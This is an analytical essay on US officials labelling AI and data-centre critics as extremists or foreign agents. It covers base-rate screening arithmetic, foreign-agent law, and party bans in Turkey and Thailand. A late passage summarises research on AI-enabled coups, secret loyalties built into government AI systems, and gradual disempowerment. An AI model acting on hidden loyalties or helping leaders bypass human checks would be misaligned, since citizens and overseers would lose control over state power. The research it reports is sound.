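Wired's *US law enforcement warns of "anti-tech extremism" as AI hatred grows* (2026) draws on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished documents from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and fusion centers. New York's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau warned that AI might cause chaos within five years, and that large protests could then turn into riots and "anti-tech violent extremist activity". Wired found no mention of "anti-tech violent extremism" in the federal agencies' public guides to extremism. A fusion center in western Pennsylvania warned that states, criminals, homegrown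 extremists and environmental extremists might all attack data centres, a list so broad that it gives security guards little to act on.

New York's analysts were working from one alarming case, the Zizians, a small group with extreme beliefs about AI. Prosecutors have charged three of its members with murder. The analysts predicted that "paranoid views regarding AI" might spread after the trial, and described a belief that godlike AI is coming soon and that people must make sure it follows human morality. Without the word "godlike", that description roughly fits the work of many alignment researchers, so an officer who used it to find dangerous people would flag staff at AI companies.

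Wired concludes that the Trump administration has turned domestic surveillance against speech that challenges the White House. It connects the documents to NSPM-7, the 2025 memorandum on networks that foster political violence. The passages it quotes support the narrower conclusion that analysts invented a very broad category and put peaceful people in it.

Researchers outside the police are also worried, as the title of GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) shows. Combs (2026) reports another possible cause in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*. Some people may become desperate when they hear that AI is inevitable and will overturn their lives. An agency that took this seriously would have to consider technology executives' speeches as well as their critics' posts.

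### Fifty people among two million

Even a very good screening system has difficulty finding a few dangerous people in a large movement. Suppose that 2 million people in a country oppose AI systems, that 50 of them would commit a serious attack, and that a screen of their public posts flags 90 percent of the dangerous people and 1 percent of the others. The screen would flag 45 dangerous people and about 20,000 others.

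| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 20,000 | 20,045 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 1,979,950 | 1,979,955 |
| Total | 50 | 1,999,950 | 2,000,000 |

Only one in 445 flagged people is dangerous. If investigating each flagged person took one investigator a week, and investigators worked 45 weeks a year, the police would need nearly 450 investigators for a year and would still miss five attackers.

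Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. The screen wrongly flags only a small share of harmless people, but harmless people outnumber dangerous ones 40,000 to one, so most of the people it flags are harmless. For half of the people it flags to be dangerous, it could wrongly flag only about one in 44,000 harmless people.

The figures of 90 percent and 1 percent are also generous. Measuring them would require testing the screen on many known attackers, and there have been only a handful, so an agency that buys such a system is mostly trusting the company that sells it.

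Screening people a second time helps most when the second test's errors are unrelated to those of the first. If such a test were just as accurate, about 40 dangerous people and 200 harmless ones would remain, so roughly one in six would be dangerous. But a second program that reads the same angry posts will tend to make the same mistakes, so the police need a different kind of evidence. Suppose half of the dangerous people try to buy components for a firebomb, and only one harmless person in 100,000 does something that looks similar. Reports from shopkeepers would then flag 25 dangerous people and 20 harmless ones, a far better ratio than screening posts could achieve.

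Lawful protest is a much worse indicator. Suppose that 5 percent of opponents have joined a disruptive protest. If the dangerous people are just as likely to have joined, the protesters include two or three of them and about 100,000 others. That is the same proportion as in the whole movement, so knowing that someone protested does not help the police judge whether that person is dangerous. Even if the dangerous people were ten times as likely to join, only about one protester in 4,000 would be dangerous.

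A flag from the screen still makes a person 90 times as likely to be dangerous, raising the chance from one in 40,000 to one in 445. That might justify a quick and harmless step, such as an officer rereading the post to see whether it names a place or a date. It can't justify visiting somebody's employer, putting them on a watch list or refusing to let them board a plane, because 444 out of 445 people would suffer it despite posing no danger. An official who answers that one missed attack could be catastrophic is using the Hand formula, in which a large enough harm makes up for almost any lack of evidence.

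### The claim of foreign direction

Some politicians believe the opposition is directed from abroad. In June 2026 Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Justice Department to investigate a network of foreign actors, "led by the Chinese Communist Party", that he said was trying to manipulate American opinion on data centres. *Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"* (Klippenstein, 2026) quotes his letter. Cotton's main example was Neville Roy Singham, an American technology entrepreneur in Shanghai who finances left-wing organisations in the United States. Cotton called the Chinese government the "ultimate paymaster". Singham has denied taking instructions from any government. A few days before Cotton's request, Republicans on a House committee had asked the FBI for a briefing on similar concerns.

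On 14 September President Trump went much further, posting about a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that he said pleased only China, and warning "Traitors" to beware. In another post he said the outburst was happening only because the United States was ahead of every other country. A few days later he wrote that the government would look for "BAD" and could use the existing criminal and civil justice system to do it.

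Trump inferred that China was directing opposition to data centres because China benefits from it. China may well be pleased when an American town rejects a data centre, but that does not show it was involved. To show foreign direction, the government would need evidence of payments, instructions or fake accounts.

Cotton's claim is more specific, and investigators could test it. It may be right about some organisations, but it could hardly explain the size of the opposition. Raw Story's *Trump brands AI skeptics 'traitors' as his DOJ threatens prison* (2026) cites a Gallup survey in which 71 percent of Americans, including 63 percent of Republicans, opposed a data centre in their area. A network of left-wing groups is unlikely to have produced that much opposition among Republicans.

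Data on how the anger spreads online also suggest domestic causes. The Soufan Center, a research group that studies extremism, collected posts about data centres, mainly on X and Reddit, from July 2025 to July 2026. The number of posts rose from April 2026, and the peaks mostly followed news stories. One came in late May, when residents of Georgia blamed the construction of a Meta data centre for their dirty drinking water and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez took a jar of it to a congressional hearing. Another followed news that a Kentucky farming family had turned down $26 million for land. The main complaints were about electricity and water.

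The study does not estimate how many of the accounts were foreign. A foreign operation could wait for a story like the one in Georgia and then spread it. Researchers could look for one by checking whether many accounts posted the same words within minutes, or whether accounts that had never mentioned data centres all began to in the same week. Finding one would not show that the story was false, since the water in the jar was brown.

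### What foreign-agent law requires

On 16 September 2026, two days after Trump's first post, the Justice Department published a notice warning citizens and noncitizens that anyone who acts "as an agent of any foreign power" in public activities must register or face up to five years in prison. These activities include demonstrations "designed to further the propaganda or other goals" of that power. Raw Story points out that the notice does not mention AI, data centres or any particular protest. The department also promised in the notice to respect the First Amendment.

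Klippenstein connects the notice to Trump's posts, which the timing makes plausible, but this is an inference. He also describes the notice as covering anyone who furthers a foreign power's goals, omitting the crucial condition that the person must be that power's agent. In Wisconsin Bail Out the People Movement's *The First Amendment belongs to the people, not to the U.S. government* (2026), other activists interpret the notice as a threat to themselves and others who protest against the war on Iran and the blockade of Cuba. A vague warning can frighten several movements at once, whichever it was meant for.

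Two laws are involved. Congress passed the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) in 1938 to expose Nazi propaganda. According to Caplin & Drysdale's *Your Guide to Foreign Agents Registration Act Rules*, it hoped that a "spotlight of pitiless publicity" would deter propagandists. Prosecutors have to establish three main things before somebody must register:

1. There is a foreign principal, which can be a government, a party, a company or a private person abroad.
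2. The accused acts as its agent, meaning at its order or request, or under its direction or control. The request may also come through an intermediary that the principal controls or largely finances.
3. The accused does certain kinds of work for it in the United States, such as trying to influence public opinion or government policy.

Exemptions apply, and a registered agent may keep campaigning as long as the public can see who is behind the campaign. The second law, section 951 of the federal criminal code, covers only agents of foreign governments and officials. Wiley's *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026) explains that section 951 cases usually involve spying or other clandestine work.

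A resident who repeats a Chinese newspaper's arguments against data centres is not an agent under either law, because nobody asked her to. Singham's network is a harder case. FARA can treat an American citizen who lives abroad as a foreign principal, so prosecutors might not need to prove a link to Beijing. But they would have to show that an organisation acted at his request or under his direction, and a donation alone doesn't prove that.

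The word "request" is worryingly vague. In 1982 a federal appeals court said that it meant something between a command and a plea, which gives an ambitious prosecutor plenty of room to interpret it broadly. A campaigner in Ohio who posted a leaflet because a Canadian environmental group had asked her to might need legal advice.

Prosecutors once tried to prove that a group was a foreign agent mainly by showing that its opinions were similar to those of a foreign organisation. In 1951 they charged the writer W. E. B. Du Bois and four colleagues with failing to register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). Their Peace Information Center had circulated a Soviet-supported international petition against nuclear weapons. The judge acquitted them before the defence had presented its case, because the government had not shown that a foreign organisation controlled the centre. According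 to Reason, the Justice Department enforced the law much more cautiously after that. There were only seven criminal prosecutions under FARA between 1966 and 2016, according to *Deputy Assistant Attorney General National Security Division Adam Hickey Delivers Remarks*.

Foreign governments do sometimes direct American activists. In August 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the convictions of four people, including the leaders of the African People's Socialist Party, for conspiring to act as Russian agents. The Militant's *US court upholds ‘Foreign Agents Registration’ law conviction* (2026) criticises the ruling and points out that the defendants had been acquitted of actually acting as agents. The combination of verdicts is uncomfortable, but prosecutors had evidence of contacts with a particular Russian and of money from him, which is much stronger evidence than a shared opinion.

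A November 2026 indictment is a clearer example of what these laws are for. In the US Department of Justice's *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia* (2026), prosecutors allege that Igor D'iu conducted surveillance of a Silicon Valley technology and defence company. They charged him with stalking and identity document fraud as well as acting for a foreign government. He could have done what he is accused of without help from protesters.

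The September notice is also hard to reconcile with the department's policy. According to Morrison Foerster's *New Advisory Opinions Expand FARA's Reach*, the attorney general said in February 2025 that the department would bring criminal charges under FARA only in cases of traditional espionage. If that policy still holds, the department is using a warning about demonstrations to threaten people it doesn't intend to prosecute. Wiley, however, thinks the notice may signal more enforcement.

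### Why the mistakes recur

Du Bois's prosecutors assumed that people with similar goals must be taking orders from the same leader. The assumption is tempting because it makes a large, confusing movement seem simple, and because it is occasionally true. The Venona telegrams, for example, showed that some American communists were working for Moscow. Investigators who believe in a hidden leader can then treat a lack of evidence as proof that the leader is well hidden.

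The Department of Homeland Security appears to have assumed that an organised network was behind the violence in Minnesota, where people were protesting against immigration raids. *DOJ and DHS break the law in their hopeless quest* (Froomkin, 2026) describes Operation Puppet Master, in which undercover agents attended protest meetings in churches and schools to look for such a network. Froomkin says they found basically nothing. This is too strong if the 15 people he mentions are the ones in the US Department of Justice's *15 Members of Direct Action Minnesota*, since those charges include assaults on federal officers. But charges against 15 members of a local group fall far short of showing that a central organiser directed the violence.

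Analysts also mistake angry words for plans. In a year of data, the Soufan Center found hundreds of posts with threatening language, a small fraction of all posts against data centres. Most direct threats were against infrastructure. The least credible ones tended to combine a word like "fire" or "arson" with a vague target, such as "a data center" or "everyone involved". People also posted pictures of guillotines under announcements of new sites, with no sign that they meant to act.

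Police can also make the opposite mistake and overlook a real threat, with worse results. On 5 January 2021 an FBI office in Virginia reported that people online were calling for "war" in Washington the next day. The report reached the Capitol Police that evening, but their chief said it did not reach him. Some of the posts included a map of the tunnels under the Capitol and places to meet. They named a target and a date, while most posts about data centres name neither. If an agency sends out a warning about every post with a guillotine in it, a busy commander is more likely to overlook a specific threat.

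Secrecy then keeps outsiders from correcting the errors. The Philadelphia bulletin was marked "for official use only", and it circulated for almost six months before the people it described could read it. A reader of *Dune* could easily have explained the reference. In an earlier Pennsylvania case, Sledge and Biddle recall, the state's homeland security office paid a private firm for reports on groups that included opponents of fracking. Governor Ed Rendell apologised in 2010, which he could do only because the reports had become public.

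Outsiders who see intelligence files are often unimpressed. In 2012 investigators for a US Senate subcommittee reviewed 610 draft reports that fusion centres had sent to the Department of Homeland Security over 13 months. The department's reviewers had cancelled 188 of them, some because they described lawful activity. The investigators found no report that had exposed a terrorist plot. The department said the study was out of date and ignored other work the centres did. Both objections may be right, but the cancellations show that reviewers with the authority to reject reports can stop some bad ones before they spread.

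Private monitoring could make misjudgements even harder to correct. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*, reports that the company is building its own system to monitor critics. A company has an interest in treating critics as a security problem, and activists cannot use public records laws to request their files from it.

Incentives make all these mistakes more likely. If an analyst fails to mention a group and one of its members sets fire to a substation, there will be an inquiry, but probably nothing happens to her if she names 20 harmless groups. She can therefore protect herself by warning about everyone. Each warning also becomes a source for the next one. The Philadelphia analysts relied on news articles, a journal article and Homeland Security reports based on public sources. Another fusion center could now cite their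 bulletin as evidence of a national trend, even though nobody has discovered a new fact.

### The ranking of eco-terrorism

The FBI has misjudged a threat from environmental extremists before. In May 2005 John Lewis, a senior counterterrorism official, told a Senate committee that the animal-rights and "eco-terrorism" movement was the leading domestic terrorist threat. The FBI attributed more than 1,200 crimes since 1990 and about $110 million in damage to the movement's extremists. It had attributed no deaths in the United States to them, whereas anti-government extremists had killed 168 people in the Oklahoma City bombing ten years earlier.

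The danger was real. A group in the Pacific Northwest that called itself the Family had burned down ranger stations, meat plants and part of a ski resort in Colorado. Arson can easily kill a firefighter, and the FBI could fairly say that the movement had been lucky not to kill anyone. The FBI could also argue that it should rank threats by future risk, and that militias had declined after Oklahoma City.

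But the ranking was a poor forecast. The Family had stopped its attacks in 2001, four years before Lewis testified. Informants and ordinary detective work solved the case soon after his testimony, and prosecutors convicted most of the members of arson and conspiracy. Far-right violence continued, and in 2009 alone attackers murdered a doctor who performed abortions in Kansas and a guard at the Holocaust museum in Washington.

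The FBI reached its ranking partly by counting incidents. Under that method a broken window and a bomb each count as one, so a movement with many vandals will outrank one with a few killers. The count also depends on where officers look. If they watch environmentalists closely, they will record more crimes by environmentalists.

This mistake harmed lawful groups. In 2010 the Justice Department's inspector general reviewed FBI investigations of Greenpeace, the animal rights group PETA and several others. He found that some of the cases had a weak factual basis and stayed open for years, though he did not find that agents had chosen the groups because of their opinions. The FBI had also classified non-violent civil disobedience under "acts of terrorism", and as a result put some activists on a terrorist watch list.

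Police could overstate the threat to AI systems by adding up posts, protests, broken windows and firebombs and calling the total a wave of anti-tech extremism. They could avoid this by publishing separate annual figures for deaths, injuries, hours of lost service and repair costs, and by saying which attacks an organisation had planned or paid for. In the figures for 2025 and 2026, the Berlin blackouts would account for most of the hours of service lost to domestic attackers, and the Philadelphia protests would not appear at all.

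## How the power to restrict is abused

Officials abuse the power to restrict when they use it to benefit themselves or their allies, whatever danger they cite. This differs from overstating a threat, which an analyst may do sincerely. Outsiders can rarely prove officials' motives, which are often mixed. But it is suspicious if officials enforce a rule only against their critics, or first cite a danger shortly before a vote they might lose.

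### Closing rival parties in Turkey

Turkey banned 25 parties between 1962 and 2009. Many were either Islamist, like Refah, or pro-Kurdish. Former members usually founded a new party, and prosecutors often tried to close that one too.

In July 2007 Turkey's Justice and Development Party (AKP), whose founders included former members of banned Islamist parties, won 47 percent of the vote and stayed in government. In March 2008 the chief prosecutor asked the Constitutional Court to close the party for violating the separation of religion and state, and to bar 71 politicians from politics for five years, including the prime minister, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and the president, Abdullah Gül. His evidence included 61 speeches and actions by Erdoğan.

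Six of the 11 judges voted to close the party, one short of the seven needed. Before a constitutional amendment in 2001, six would have been enough. Ten judges found that the party had become a centre of anti-secular activity, and the court halved its state funding.

The AKP was an unusual victim of abuse because it was the governing party. Judges and prosecutors also hold state power, though, and many of them belonged to a secular establishment that kept losing elections to religious parties. Closing the AKP would have given that establishment power it couldn't win at the polls. Some of the judges may still have been sincere, and Erdoğan's later concentration of power makes their fears look less foolish.

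In December 2009 the same court unanimously closed the Democratic Society Party (DTP), a pro-Kurdish party, and barred 37 of its politicians for five years. This time the government opposed the closure. The state faced a real threat from the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group that the DTP's leaders refused to call terrorist. But the prosecutor also treated the DTP's demands for schooling in Kurdish and a federal system as evidence that it took orders from the PKK's imprisoned leader. By that reasoning, any party that made the same demands would be guilty. In 2016 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the politicians' words and actions did not amount to support for the PKK.

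Erdoğan's side later benefited from the same power. In 2021 a prosecutor applied to close the next large pro-Kurdish party, the HDP, after repeated demands from the nationalist party that gave Erdoğan his majority in parliament. The application affected the 2023 election without any ruling, because the HDP ran its candidates under another party's name in case the court closed it before the vote.

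### Dissolving an election winner in Thailand

Move Forward won 151 of the 500 seats in Thailand's lower house in May 2023, more than any other party. It had campaigned to reform the law against insulting the royal family, which carries up to 15 years in prison for each offence. Senators chosen by the former military government then stopped the party's leader, Pita Limjaroenrat, from becoming prime minister. In August 2024 the Constitutional Court unanimously dissolved Move Forward and barred its executives from politics for ten years, holding that its campaign to amend the law undermined the constitutional monarchy.

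The judges could rely on Thailand's constitution, which forbids anyone to violate the king's revered position. The bill that Move Forward's MPs proposed in 2021 would have kept the offence of lèse-majesté but shortened the sentences and let only the royal household bring complaints. It would also have exempted good-faith criticism and true statements from punishment, and moved the offence out of the criminal code's chapter on national security. The court counted these changes against the party because they would have weakened the monarchy's legal protection. But Thais could have voted as freely afterwards as before, and a later parliament could have reversed the changes. The party's dissolution mainly benefited the army and its royalist allies, whose influence Move Forward wanted to reduce.

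The party's remaining MPs regrouped within days as the People's Party, which came second in the February 2026 election, according to Arab News' *Thai opposition leader goes on trial over royal insult law* (2026). Its leader is one of 44 people on trial at the Supreme Court, accused of ethics breaches over the 2021 bill. If they lose, the court could bar them from office for life.

In *Courts against reform* (2026), Political Prisoners in Thailand, a blog that campaigns against the royal-insult law, describes the testimony of the first witness, an investigator from the anti-corruption commission. He acknowledged that no law explicitly makes it an offence to propose legislation and that investigators had not considered court judgments favourable to the defendants. The Thai outlet Spring News (2026) reports that the defence is relying on 13 academics and that the court plans to finish its hearings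 by March 2027.

A government could abuse the power to restrict opposition by writing an AI system into its constitution. A bill to switch the system off would then count as an attack on the constitutional order, even if its sponsors acted peacefully.

### Petty rules at American hearings

Local officials can silence a critic without going to a constitutional court. Police in the United States arrested at least 37 people for protesting against data centres between January and early August 2026, according to a Futurism count cited in Tom's Hardware's *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far for protesting* (2026). Most had broken only minor rules. On 12 other occasions, someone called the police to a confrontation between politicians and protesters.

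In February, Darren Blanchard, a farmer, spoke against a proposed data centre at a council meeting in Claremore, Oklahoma. He exceeded his three-minute limit by about 30 seconds. Police took him away in handcuffs, and the city charged him with trespassing, which carries a $200 penalty. He pleaded not guilty, and there was still no verdict by early September.

Lux Claridge, a teacher in Emporia, Kansas, clapped during a presentation at a city meeting in July. Police dragged Claridge out, and the city held the teacher for eight hours on charges of disorderly conduct and interfering with an officer. It dropped both charges in August, according to 404 Media's *Charges Dropped Against Person Who Clapped at a City Data Center Meeting*. In the meantime, the commission had responded to the incident by moving its meetings online and suspending public comment for several weeks "in the interest of public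 safety".

A council can reasonably limit speeches to three minutes, because the last people in the queue might otherwise never speak. Officers may remove someone who won't stop. But removing the speaker is enough to restore order, and an arrest adds a punishment. Police in Texas arrested a man in his driveway a week after he said "bullshit" at a public meeting, too late for the arrest to restore order there.

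Two cases from Imperial County, California, show the difference between silencing a critic and answering a threat. According to Blaze Media's *The AI boom is turning public meetings into crime scenes* (2026), an opinion column, police arrested Ismael Arvizu after he applauded when another resident talked of a petition to recall the county's supervisors. Prosecutors charged him with offences including threatening a public official. *El Centro resident arrested for allegedly making online threats* reports that deputies arrested a 22-year-old man for allegedly posting explicit threats of violence against a developer. If the allegation is true, the arrest was right whatever the man thought of data centres. The county did not publish the threats, so outsiders can't yet check the allegation.

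Some of the charges have been much more serious than trespass. After a University of Michigan event about a data centre, protesters were charged with breaking and entering and felony larceny, according to stopthedatacenter's *arrestees need your help*, an appeal by local activists. Those charges were later dropped, and the activists say the county prosecutor publicly agreed that they should not have been brought. Seven people have since been charged with disorderly conduct.

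Nobody seems to have published the outcomes of all 37 arrests, and 37 is small compared with the number of people who attend these meetings. But there is still an obvious conflict of interest, because the council that approves the data centre also sets the rules of the meeting and can have its critics removed.

To prove abuse, a defendant would need to show that the city treats other people more leniently. In 2019 the U.S. Supreme Court held that people who sue over an arrest in retaliation for their speech usually lose if the police had probable cause for the arrest. They can still win with objective evidence that police don't normally arrest others for the same conduct.

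Blanchard's lawyers asked Claremore for its records of earlier disturbances at public meetings, which might provide that evidence, and for video of his arrest. The city wanted to charge $17,125.44, about 86 times the penalty he faced. Nearly all of it was for lawyers to review 2,800 records. 404 Media's *Oklahoma Tells City It Can't Charge $17,125.44 for a Records Request* reports that the state attorney general's office rejected the fee and told the city to provide access promptly.

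### What companies want from designation

Companies also gain when critics go quiet. Ars Technica's *$130 billion in data center projects blocked by protests* (2026) reports that protesters blocked or delayed at least 75 American data centre projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. A developer can reasonably track local campaigns. Boguslaw's *Private Intelligence Firms Are Selling Dossiers on AI and Data Center Critics* (2026) describes a trade that goes further, because a dossier on a named resident can help someone pressure her.

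In November, Boguslaw reported a claim in The American Prospect that giving AI critical-infrastructure status would largely serve to watch individual critics. The claim rests on unnamed sources, whom readers can't assess.

The published case for designation rests on real security problems that are unrelated to residents' protests. Americans for Responsible Innovation warn that attackers could corrupt the data a model learns from, copy its abilities by querying it many times, or tamper with its supply chain. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) adds that no federal agency is responsible for leading the national response to an attack on a data centre. Americans for Responsible Innovation also want Congress to let the government set minimum security standards for AI companies, which they would have little reason to request if they only wanted to spy on protesters.

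However, a company with good security reasons for supporting designation may also have a second motive. It could support designation to get free threat intelligence, then use the same channel to send the police a list of campaigners.

The rules on sharing information would therefore matter more than the designation. A 2015 law on cyber threats required companies to remove personal information not directly related to a threat before they shared data. An equivalent rule for physical threats would let a company report a man who posted a plan to burn a substation, but not the 300 people who signed a petition against the site. If the industry lobbied against such a rule, Boguslaw's claim would look much stronger.

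### Watching critics with the system they criticise

Unlike a pipeline, an AI system can sometimes identify the people who campaign against it. The welfare agency's system already holds claimants' addresses and bank details, and the agency could check its claimant records against the names on a petition. A company that runs a chatbot could search users' conversations for people drafting leaflets against its data centres.

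The base-rate problem makes it very hard to find 50 attackers among 2 million opponents, but finding the opponents is much easier. Suppose a country has 60 million people, and a screen of their posts flags 90 percent of the 2 million who oppose AI systems and 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 1.8 million opponents and 580,000 others, so about three in four of the people flagged would be opponents. That list would be very useful to a government that wanted to know who its critics were, even though it would be almost useless to police looking for arsonists.

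Governments have begun to use AI in similar ways. In March 2025 Axios reported that the US State Department would use AI to review foreign students' social media accounts and cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. Even if every judgement were correct, officials would be penalising people for opinions without having to convince a jury.

AI can also replace the people who might refuse to take part. On the night the Berlin Wall opened in 1989, the border officer Harald Jäger let the crowd through without orders. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that would-be dictators have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials. They worry that leaders could replace these people with AI systems loyal only to the leaders, or that somebody could build a secret loyalty into systems that a whole government uses.

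Citizens can lose influence without anyone planning a coup, through steps that can each look like ordinary cost savings. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that states serve their people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does most of that work, a government loses less by ignoring the public and needs fewer people to control it.

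Both arguments face good objections. Norway earns a great deal from oil and gas and is still one of the most democratic countries in the world, so a government can stay responsive even when much of its money doesn't come from taxing workers. Human officials are also an unreliable check. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, roughly one for every 180 citizens, and most of them followed orders for decades. A well-designed AI system might refuse unlawful orders more consistently than they did, and keep a record of every request. Davidson and colleagues recommend building systems that refuse to help with a coup.

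That solution can fail because whoever controls the system may be able to remove the refusal. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began largely because the company would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon replied that it wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes and had no plans for such surveillance. Whoever was right, the Pentagon could look for another supplier, so one company's refusal offers limited protection.

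American juries can still check prosecutors by refusing to convict. The Justice Department has largely failed to win felony convictions against protesters it accused of assaulting federal officers, according to the Associated Press' *As DOJ went after protesters for felony assault, juries and judges* (2026). An AI system can't replace those jurors without a fundamental change in the law, but it could more easily help officials impose penalties that never reach a jury, such as a delayed benefit, a failed background check or a cancelled visa.

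### How far safeguards would have helped

An independent court can protect people from this abuse. In Kansas, a judge dismissed a lawsuit that the city of Edgerton had brought against residents for filing a petition against data centres. Johnson County Post's *Judge dismisses Edgerton’s lawsuit against residents who filed anti-data center petition* (2026) reports that the city had argued that their proposal was really a zoning rule, which residents can't put forward by petition. In Thailand, by contrast, the court carried out the abuse. A Senate chosen by the military had to approve new Constitutional Court judges, so the court was not clearly independent of the people who gained from its ruling. Requiring more than a simple majority saved Turkey's AKP from being dissolved, but it would not have saved Thailand's Move Forward or Turkey's DTP, because the judges in those cases were unanimous.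 Courts also act too late to prevent a detention that lasts only eight hours.

**Disclosure of evidence** helps most where officials enforce a rule selectively, because only their records can show how they treated everyone else. It could help Blanchard prove abuse, though it came after his arrest. It would not have saved Move Forward, because its bill was public and the dispute was over whether proposing it was wrong. Public records laws generally don't cover a private firm's dossiers. Legislators could close part of that gap by making police disclose, after a delay, what companies had told them about people who were not later charged.

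An expiry date limits the damage from a restriction that officials would otherwise forget or quietly keep, but it does little if the restriction achieves its purpose before it expires. The DTP politicians' bans lasted five years and those on Move Forward's executives will last ten, long enough to keep them out of at least one election. An emergency restriction on a political group should therefore expire before the next election, and renewal should require opposition votes. Even these rules would not have helped the HDP, which changed its election plans because of a pending case.

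Barring ministers from extending a list of protected sites on their own is meant to keep a law written for power stations from later covering the premises of a minister's allies. It would not have changed the Turkish, Thai or American cases, because none of them depended on such a list. Britain's addition of life sciences to its list shows that a vote is not enough if legislators can only accept or reject what the minister proposes. Extending the list should require an ordinary act, which legislators can amend. The same principle would stop a CISA director from bringing an AI company within the scope of heavier penalties just by adding it to a sector.

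Compensation works best against small abuses. If Emporia had to pay Claridge $10,000 for eight hours in custody, officials in other towns would probably think harder before arresting someone for clapping, although taxpayers would bear the cost, not the officials who ordered the arrest. Compensation is a much weaker deterrent when an abuse could help someone win or keep control of a country. The Strasbourg court awarded the DTP's two leaders €30,000 each, but this came more than six years after the party closed and could not make up for the elections it had missed.

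A duty to maintain fallbacks would not have prevented any of these abuses, because nobody involved claimed that a vital system was about to fail. It would matter in a future case where ministers said that criticism of an AI system put lives at risk. If the agency had recently paid benefits by hand for a day and published the results, anyone could check the ministers' claim. The caseworkers who made the payments could also notice and refuse an order to delay payments to critics.
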